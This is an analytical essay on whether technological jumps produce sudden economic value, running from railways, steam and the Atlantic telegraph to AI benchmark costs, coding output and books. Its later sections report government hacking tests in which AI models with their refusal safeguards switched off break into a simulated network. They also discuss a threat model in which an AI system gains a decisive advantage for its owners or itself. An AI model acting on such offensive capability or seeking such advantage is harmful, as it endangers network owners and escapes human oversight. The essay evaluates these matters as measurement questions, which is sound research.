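If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. This example comes from *Social savings* (Leunig 2010), a review of the method. Historians usually express the saving as a share of national income.

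The formula assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. They seldom would, and the resulting error grows with the fall in price. Suppose people spend the same total amount on a good whatever it costs. The gain to buyers is then smaller than the social saving:

| Fall in price | Buyers' gain as a share of the social saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| Twofold | 69% |
| Fivefold | 40% |
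| Tenfold | 26% |
| Hundredfold | 5% |

Leunig gives the first four figures, and the last follows from the same formula. A social saving is therefore least reliable for the very large jumps that matter most here. It is still a good upper limit on the direct gain to users, which is how the economic historian Robert Fogel first used it.

### Railways

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the shift of traffic from water to rail is weak evidence that the railway was indispensable to American growth. If two services are nearly interchangeable, a tiny difference in price will move almost all the traffic to the cheaper one. Historians had treated the railway as indispensable partly because it took so much traffic from canals and rivers. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, and by 1889 railways carried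 five times as much as boats.

The size of the railway's technical gain depends on what it replaced. Fogel estimated that hauling a ton one mile by wagon cost 25 cents. Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York by rail cost about half a cent per ton-mile, nearly 50 times less than the wagon cost. Shipping it by water cost 0.14 cents per ton-mile, about a quarter of the rail rate.

Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same wheat, corn, pork and beef from the main markets of the Midwest to those of the East and South without railways. There were about 15.7 million tons of it. Fogel's rates and distances imply an actual freight bill of about $88 million, compared with $49 million by water. So on freight charges alone, the railways were costing the country money. Fogel then put a price on each disadvantage of water transport:

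| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Freight charges by water, less actual charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost in transit | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Capital costs of waterways that water rates did not cover | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest item in Fogel's estimate is the cost of slow boats and frozen water, the usual objections to canals. He assumed that boats took a month longer than trains and could not run for five months of the year. Eastern and southern cities could have coped by holding an extra half-year's supply, worth $297 million. Financing that stock at 6% interest would have cost $18 million a year, and storing it would have cost another $30 million.

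The $70 million total was 0.6% of the $12 billion national product. Even if the railways had carried these goods for free, the saving would have been only 1.3%. Fogel calculated that losing 1% of national income would have set the economy back about three months.

These figures cover only long-distance trade in farm products. Railways saved more on short trips from farms to nearby markets, where the alternative was often a wagon. In a review of Fogel's 1964 book, Lance Davis reports that the savings on these short trips equalled 1.8% to 2.8% of national product, depending on the method. The figure falls to between 1.0% and 1.2% if the country would have built more canals and better roads instead. Leunig reports that Fogel's upper estimate for all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7%.

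Estimates of the saving from railroads depend most on what people are assumed to have used instead. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of American national income. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20% to 40%. Even for the United States, the economic historian Albert Fishlow estimated about twice Fogel's figure. He also found that only 8% of the total saving came from the busy trunk lines, because many of them ran alongside good waterways.

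Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated the value of railways from land prices instead. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and combined the results into a measure of each county's *market access*, which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other places. A new line can improve access even for counties it doesn't run through. They compared changes in access between 1870 and 1890 with changes in farmland values. This comparison gives weaker evidence than a natural experiment would, because railway companies chose where to build.

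In the 2013 version of the study, a 1% increase in market access raised land values by about 1.1%, and removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 64%. This figure can't be compared directly with Fogel's result, because land value is a stock of wealth and national product is a yearly flow. If American farmland was worth about $8 billion and returned 6% a year, the loss would have been about $310 million a year, or 2.6% of national product. That is similar to Fogel's estimates for farm products before he allowed for new canals and roads.

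The two approaches differ more on how well the country could have adapted to having no railroads. In Fogel's estimates, extra canals and better roads would have removed around half of the railroads' saving on short trips. In the land-value estimates, new canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, and better roads 20%.

Estimates also rise when they include manufacturing. Social-saving calculations assume that an extra unit of output is worth only what it costs to make. But if factories were producing too little, an extra $100 of output might need only $80 of labour, materials and capital, so cheaper transport would create value beyond the saving on freight by leading them to expand. Between 1860 and 1880, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in a county's market access raised its manufacturing productivity by about 20%.

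The economic historian Paul David raised a related objection in 1969. He argued that if cheaper transport lets factories grow, and their costs fall as they grow, the benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the principle but calls the tenfold figure a very strong claim, since David named no industries that fit it. The mail-order company Sears is a plausible example. Sears had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could not have served its large market by canal.

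### Steam engines and electric motors

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. Much of this gain reached buyers of power. The yearly cost of a horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell by about two-thirds between 1760 and 1800, although the 1760 figure is for an engine at a mine and the 1800 figure is for one in a textile mill.

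The gain to the British economy was small because few people had a use for steam engines at their price. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power. Leunig reports an estimate by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann that all steam engines were worth about 0.2% of national income that year. Watt's improvements accounted for about half of that.

This estimate depends on water power being a cheap alternative to steam. That is reasonable for 1800, when replacing every steam engine would have required about 30% more water power. By 1870, it would have required about nine times as much water power as Britain had, and suitable rivers would have run out long before that.

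Steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. It became much more useful when engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, which cut coal use to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. To trace the effect on the economy, Crafts used *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per worker into the part due to extra equipment and the part due to greater efficiency. The table gives the contribution of steam in percentage points a year:

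| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 0.4% over the forty years to 1800 and by about 8% in the twenty years after 1850. Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and the main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the invention.

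The main uncertainty is how much steam helped in ways the accounts do not include. Before 1850 it probably helped very little in these ways, because inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Later engines delivered smoother power and may have made it easier for factories to grow and cluster. Counting these later benefits would make the delay look longer.

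Electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations, according to work by David that Crafts cites. Factories had to change before they could benefit much from electric motors. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Replacing the engine with one large motor did not change that layout. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the factory around the flow of work, but this often required a new building.

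A hypothetical factory illustrates why the layout mattered more than the power. If power makes up 3% of the factory's costs, even free electricity saves only 3%. If wages make up half the costs and a better layout lets each worker produce 20% more, the saving is about 8%. The most important assumption in any estimate of what electric motors were worth is how much of the saving from layout to attribute to the motor, which is a matter of judgement. Growth accounts normally record that saving as a general improvement in efficiency, not as a contribution from electricity.

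By these standards, computers affected the economy quickly. Crafts gives the contribution of information and communications technology to American productivity growth as 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's contribution in its best period. But this growth came three to four decades after the cost of computing began to fall steeply.

Less well-known improvements can be worth more than a famous machine. Leunig reports an estimate that better toll roads were worth at least 1.65% of British national income in 1815, eight times the figure for steam in 1800. Leunig also calculates that Ford's production line was worth about 1% of American national income by 1916. The real price of a Model T had fallen by $786 in seven years, and Ford sold 577,036 of them that year. Because the price fell to about a third of its earlier level, buyers' actual gain was perhaps half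 as large, but it arrived within a decade. A production line lowers the cost of an entire product that people already want, while Watt's engine lowered the cost of one input that most producers didn't yet use.

### The Atlantic telegraph

The Atlantic telegraph affected the economy much faster, but only at the second attempt. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the fastest system that could carry a 140-character message across the ocean. By this measure, the first cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years, and the 1866 cable was another jump of 1,335 years.

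The first transatlantic cable was of almost no use. Its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). After about 400 messages, a higher voltage meant to strengthen the signal destroyed the insulation, and one Boston newspaper asked whether the cable had been a "humbug". Accounts of how long it lasted range from three to six weeks.

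Whether there was even a technical jump depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of data a system can carry by the distance it can carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. That result relies on a curve that allows growth to speed up. It also covers all telecommunications, including telegraphs, which already worked on land before 1858. The Atlantic record jumped partly because it includes only systems that could cross an ocean.

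The *Great Eastern* laid the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable, which began carrying messages on 28 July 1866. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used the cable's arrival as a natural experiment. Cotton made up more than half of American exports at the time. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, so they had to guess what British mills would pay when it arrived. Before the cable, their latest news from Liverpool was usually about ten days old.

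Steinwender used detailed cotton reports from newspapers in both cities to compile data on exports, freight charges, the age of the latest foreign news and prices for the same grade of cotton. The data cover 604 working days, from a year before the connection to a year after it.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of latest news (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| Liverpool price less New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
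| Variance of that price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 | +37% |

Comparing two years can mislead, especially when the first began three months after the American Civil War ended. Steinwender argues that merchants could not have planned around the date of the successful cable, because it was the fifth attempt in almost ten years and few people expected it to work. The results also hold after adjustments for freight costs and the supply of cotton.

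The second defence uses variation in the age of the news within each year, which arose because the weather let some steamships cross faster than others and because the cable occasionally broke. The price gap was more erratic when the news was older. But once Steinwender allows for the difference between the two years, this relationship is estimated too imprecisely to be convincing alone.

The most persuasive test compares how New York cotton prices responded to news that merchants had and to news they didn't yet have. Before the transatlantic cable, New York prices responded to the old Liverpool price brought by ship, but not to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could know. In 1865, for example, cotton rose 12% in Liverpool within two days, but New York prices and exports jumped only when the news arrived on 9 October, nine days after the surge in demand. After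 the cable, New York prices followed the previous day's Liverpool price.

To estimate the gain, Steinwender calculated how much value the merchants lost by shipping the wrong amount:

loss on a day's shipment ≥ (price gap)² / (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply)).

The price gap is the Liverpool price when the cotton arrived, minus both the New York price when it left and the cost of transport. The slopes measure how much an extra bale changes the price in each city. Because the formula squares the gap, an error of four pence causes sixteen times as much harm as an error of one penny. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from making the gap less erratic, and the rest from increasing the average amount of trade.

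The cable was worth about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4% to 13%. The most important assumption is that Steinwender measured the two slopes correctly, since steeper slopes would mean a smaller gain. The estimate leaves out some later benefits, such as smaller stocks of cotton and the growth of trade in futures, which are contracts for later delivery.

This gain was large relative to the trade but small relative to the economy. The fall in price distortions was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of about 7%, compared with the average American tariff of 3% that the North American Free Trade Agreement removed in 1994. If all American cotton ports benefited equally and no other trade benefited, the gain was about 3% of total exports. Even if exports had been a tenth of national product, the gain would have been only 0.3% of national product.

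The effect was prompt because merchants had to change very little. Land telegraphs already ran to the coasts, and the cotton exchanges had newsrooms that gave members the latest prices for free. The cable brought fresher news into a system that merchants knew how to use, whereas the electric motor required factory owners to redesign their factories.

The telegraph is therefore the clearest case of a technical jump with a quick and measurable economic effect, but the economic jump was probably much smaller than the technical one. If the price gap had been shrinking by 1% a year before 1866, its 35% fall would be a jump of 43 years. The fall would count as a discontinuity of at least ten years if the earlier rate was below about 4%. Steinwender's prices begin only in July 1865, so the earlier rate is unknown, but no likely rate would give a jump close to the 1,335 years of the 1866 technical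 jump. The 1858 cable was a larger technical jump, but it had no lasting effect on trade because it was too slow and soon failed.

### What a single year can reveal

Few of these estimates can show whether value arrived suddenly, because most historians calculate a social saving for only one year, such as 1800 for steam or 1890 for American railways. Leunig's estimates for British railway passengers are an exception, covering every year from 1843 to 1912. Natural experiments are better for detecting sudden changes, but they usually lack the decades of earlier data needed to express the size of a change in years of progress.

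A yearly series of social savings would start at zero, and a jump from zero can't be measured in years. Slow adoption could also make the series grow smoothly after that, even if all the technical progress happened at once.

The total benefit in one year still limits how large a jump in national income could have been. By Fogel's rule that 1% of income equals about three months of growth, the upper estimate of 4.7% for American rail freight equals about 14 months, so the economy would have moved ahead by far less than ten years even if the whole benefit had arrived at once. The entire value of British steam power in 1800 equals about six weeks of growth at the rate of the time. A ten-year jump in national income would have required side benefits as large as David suggested, or a country like Mexico or Brazil, where the alternative to the railway was so poor that the railway saved tens of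 percent of income.

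## AI: benchmark scores, cost per task and measured output

Researchers have dated figures for nearly every stage between AI performance and economic value, including test scores, prices, code written and programs released, whereas historians have good estimates for railways and steam engines for only a few years. The AI series are short, and some change so fast that ten years of progress is too large a unit for measuring jumps. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls fivefold to tenfold each year. On that trend, a jump equal to ten years of progress would require the price to fall suddenly by a factor of between ten million and ten billion, so any realistic jump in the price of AI would equal only months of progress.

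### Pass-or-fail scores

In 2022 researchers reported that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew. Small models got almost no long sums right, and somewhat larger ones suddenly got many right. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the marking caused most of these jumps. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its errors are independent, and the answer has L digits, then

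share of answers fully correct = p^L.

Suppose the answers have ten digits and accuracy per digit rises by ten percentage points a year:

| Year | Digits correct | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The score in year 5 is almost six years ahead of a straight-line trend, even though the underlying skill improved at a constant pace. On a logarithmic scale there is no jump, because the score grows sixfold in the second year and only about threefold in the fifth. But a logarithmic scale can't show a score of zero, and the score on a 100-question test would be zero in both of the first two years about half the time.

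Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers, the GPT-3 models' sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently sudden abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Jason Wei, one of the researchers who had described the sudden abilities, replied that people often want an exact match. For someone who asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is not nearly as useful as 38. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) later found that, even when scores give partial credit, some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a threshold. So the scoring method explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them.

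Wei's reply matters more for the question of value. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits of the account number right is worthless. Here the metric that jumps is closer to what people want than the smooth one, which is the reverse of Grace's conjecture. The conjecture is more plausible when someone can cheaply correct a nearly right answer, because then partial success has value too.

The way a test is scored can greatly change how large a jump in performance looks. In an April 2026 hacking test, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish a 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten tries. The pass rate therefore rose from 0% to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by 38%,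 from 16 for the next best model to 22 for Mythos Preview.

### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave it only to selected organisations. The research group Epoch AI checked this claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found.

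On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests. A test that is too easy can hide a jump near the top of its range, and pass-or-fail scoring can also distort results by creating a jump near the bottom.

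The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so these organisations were also searching much harder. Nobody has published the cost per flaw, before or after, so the rise could reflect a better model, more spending or both.

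Epoch AI gives two reasons to suspect that spending explains much of Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws. A security start-up reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. And in curl, a piece of software that people had already checked heavily, including with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws are serious. That would save time for the people who check each report, and their time is probably a large part of the cost once the search itself is cheap.

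Whether seven months counts as a break also depends on what the trend holds constant. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was roughly where one would expect given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. As with the *Great Eastern*, a builder can get ahead of the trend without a new discovery by making something much bigger.

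The pace of improvement may have changed more than the level of performance. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Some of the difference may come from better data, since the institute was revising an estimate, not measuring a change in the rate as it happened.

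### The price of a fixed level of capability

Benchmark scores don't include the cost of achieving them, so researchers set a level of performance and track the lowest price at which anyone can buy it.

In the first estimates, Epoch AI found that the price of matching an older model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. These were prices per *token*, a fragment of text typically a little shorter than a word. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can cost more even when each token costs less.

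Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. They covered science questions, competition mathematics and software repair from April 2024 to November 2025. Their estimate of a fivefold to tenfold decline a year excludes models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

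Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reaches a similar figure and acknowledges that the earlier series was not ideal evidence. In one of its examples, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The rate for practical work may be lower, because small, cheap models that learn from the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

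The cost of getting the best score has risen, even as the cost of reaching any given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. A jump in the top score therefore partly reflects developers' and users' willingness to pay more for an answer. The first atomic bombs were also both very powerful and very expensive, but AI prices fall sooner. If prices kept falling tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

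Part of the fall comes from competition. Anyone with the hardware can run an *open-weight* model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Among models that got 40% to 60% of the science questions right, the lowest price dropped suddenly, but the price of open-weight models did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that sellers cut their margins, which would mean that the sudden drop did not come from a technical improvement. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold fall per year to better methods.

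### DeepSeek

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the models V3 and R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at far lower prices. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, and many commentators concluded that the cost of AI had collapsed.

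Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this two days later. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3's lower quality than the previous year's leading American models accounted for another factor of two. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did, and by his estimate it did not beat that. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he had an interest in this conclusion.

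Prices are a separate test, and they mostly support Amodei. In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $2.19 in September, and V3 cut it to $0.48 in December. At the June-to-September rate, that last 4.6-fold drop would have taken about five months instead of three, so V3 was about seven weeks ahead. On a ranking based on users' preferences, it was about ten weeks ahead. Epoch AI's fitted trend lines give $0.41 and $0.43 for the same date in December, so by this measure V3 was slightly more expensive than expected.

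These lines rest on four or five models each, including V3 itself, so they can't rule out a modest jump. But a ten-week lead would not be unusual. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology's yearly noise is roughly three quarters of its yearly progress. If that holds for something improving this quickly, the normal scatter over three months is about four months' worth of progress. V3 also lost its lead after six weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on both measures for $0.18.

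The data are inconclusive for R1. It reasons at length before it answers, so price per token is a poor measure of its cost per task, and Epoch AI's series did not cover it.

### From no successes to $168 each

Sometimes there is no earlier price to compare with. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help. The costs and times are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

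| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The test conditions favoured the models, so $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

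If a user can simply try again after each failure, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success.

The cost per success is undefined if a model never succeeds, and equals the cost of one attempt if it always does. The cost therefore goes from undefined to a few hundred dollars between one model and the next, so the change can't be measured in years of progress. The same is true of the first Xootr scooter.

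However, a model that never succeeds in a test may still have some chance of success. Suppose an attempt costs $168 and a model fails twelve times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. At that rate, a success would cost about $760, and a reliable successor would be only 4.5 times cheaper. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a success would cost $168,000, and a reliable successor would be a thousand times cheaper. We can't tell from the failures alone which case is true. According to Thesis9, the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

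Tests that the older model sometimes passed are a better measure of the improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of hacking challenges. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on one set. On another, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. If an attempt with either model cost the same, the cost per success fell by a factor of between 2 and 4.5. These gains between two successive models are large, but much smaller than going from never passing a test to always passing it.

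The median cost fell 2.6-fold between the two models that solved Zero Energy. At the usual decline of fivefold to tenfold a year, a drop of that size takes five to seven months.

A more useful series for judging value would track the lowest price of doing the job by any means, including hiring people. Skilled security testers could break into networks long before any model could, so this series would have a price at every date. It would show a jump only if the first capable model was immediately much cheaper than a human team. That seems plausible at these prices, but it depends on how a model would fare against active defenders.

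### Code written and software released

Cheaper work is valuable only if it leads to something people use. Software is the best place to check whether it does, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

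They studied three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. A developer who had adopted all three produced the following, relative to what would have happened without them:

| Stage | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
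| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Lines of code (top row) rose 17-fold, while releases (bottom row) rose 30%. Lines of code are a feature metric at best, since nobody wants a longer program for its own sake. But there is also a large gap between commits and releases: commits rose 180%, six times as much as releases.

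Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review, combine and launch the code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra people to deal with it, and a high one would mean that code can easily take the place of people. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code and human effort start with equal weight,

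output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A step's share of total cost similarly limits the gain from making that step cheaper. Both limits disappear if AI takes over the later steps.

The measurable gain to users is even smaller. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones. The marketplaces also exclude much of the software that businesses buy or write for themselves, where AI may help more.

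*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A cautious estimate, based on monthly comparisons between developers who used AI and colleagues who did not, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

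The output was not obviously padded, since the typical pull request grew larger and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished.

Monthly spending on one of the main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The higher figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is more than ten times as much as in July 2025 but still small next to wages. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month (an invented figure), the cost of a pull request fell by about half over about a year, from about $710 to $360. It fell much less than the price of AI itself because most of the cost is still the developer.

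The company's records also allow a direct test of whether better models caused jumps in output. Anthropic released three new models during the study, and programmers regarded two of them as big advances. Developers who used AI did not pull significantly further ahead of those who did not after any of the three releases. Their output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and then grew as they used it more. The test is weak, since only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it can't detect gains that reached everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues studied far more developers and found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. Together, the two studies suggest that better models raise output, but that the gain within one organisation builds over months.

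### Books

Books show what happens when AI makes a product cheaper to create and buyers then sort through the results. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new e-books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Monthly releases had been growing by roughly 10% a year and stood at about 120,000 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Three years later they had reached about 300,000, a level the earlier trend would have taken about six more years to reach. The rise was gradual rather than a sudden jump, and it steepened in 2024 and 2025.

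The average new book got worse, judging by how many readers rated it. Authors who started publishing after language models arrived mostly produced books that few people read. But readers mostly choose from the best books. In each category and month, the best hundred new books were about as good as before, and the next thousand were better than before, because many more books were competing for those places. Established authors, who tend to write more popular books, also published more.

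Reimers and Waldfogel used a model of how readers choose books to estimate that AI could eventually raise *consumer surplus* (the value readers get from books beyond what they pay) by a quarter to a half. A later summary, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), compares the books released in 2023–25 with those of 2020–22 and puts the gain at only about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak rate. If quality had fallen without the extra books, readers would have been 13% worse off.

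The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but every estimate is far smaller than the growth in titles. The number of books is a poor measure of how much better off readers are, as it was with early printing.

### Revenue, and what output figures miss

Jumps in value are hard to detect from AI developers' revenue, even though customers pay only for what they think is worth the price. If a company's revenue is already tripling every year, a new model would have to triple it overnight to produce a jump equal to one year of growth. Revenue also combines price and quantity, so a large price cut can hide a surge in use, as it did with penicillin. When customers switch to whichever company has the newest model, part of that company's gain is revenue its competitors lost. A convincing test would need monthly revenue figures for the whole industry, adjusted for price changes, from well before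 and after each release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, raised a deeper objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the strategically important point is when people can no longer do much to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, and that this could come before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth. A system that was very good at research, persuasion or hacking might give its owners, or the system itself, a decisive advantage while factories, shops and hospitals were still running much as before, and anyone waiting for a jump in output would then notice too late.

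Hacking ability shows that the first half of this argument is realistic. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview important enough to restrict, so the model at first had fewer paying customers than an open release would have brought. The Zero Energy results came from models with their safeguards off, which most customers can't buy. Neither capability would show up in national output when governments first had reason to worry about it.

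Christiano's argument about slightly worse predecessors suggests a reply. If an AI system could give someone a decisive advantage, people would already have been paying to use and improve its slightly worse predecessor, so spending on AI should rise well before such a system arrives, even if total output does not. This reply is strongest for abilities that are easy to sell. It is weaker if developers keep their best systems for their own research, because the value then appears first as faster progress inside the company and only later, if at all, as sales.

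Kokotajlo's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on national output, but measures of cost and value can still be useful. Someone worried about hacking can track the cost of a successful attack, and someone worried about AI that improves AI can track how much research a laboratory gets for its money. Both measures of cost-effectiveness can change years before national output does.
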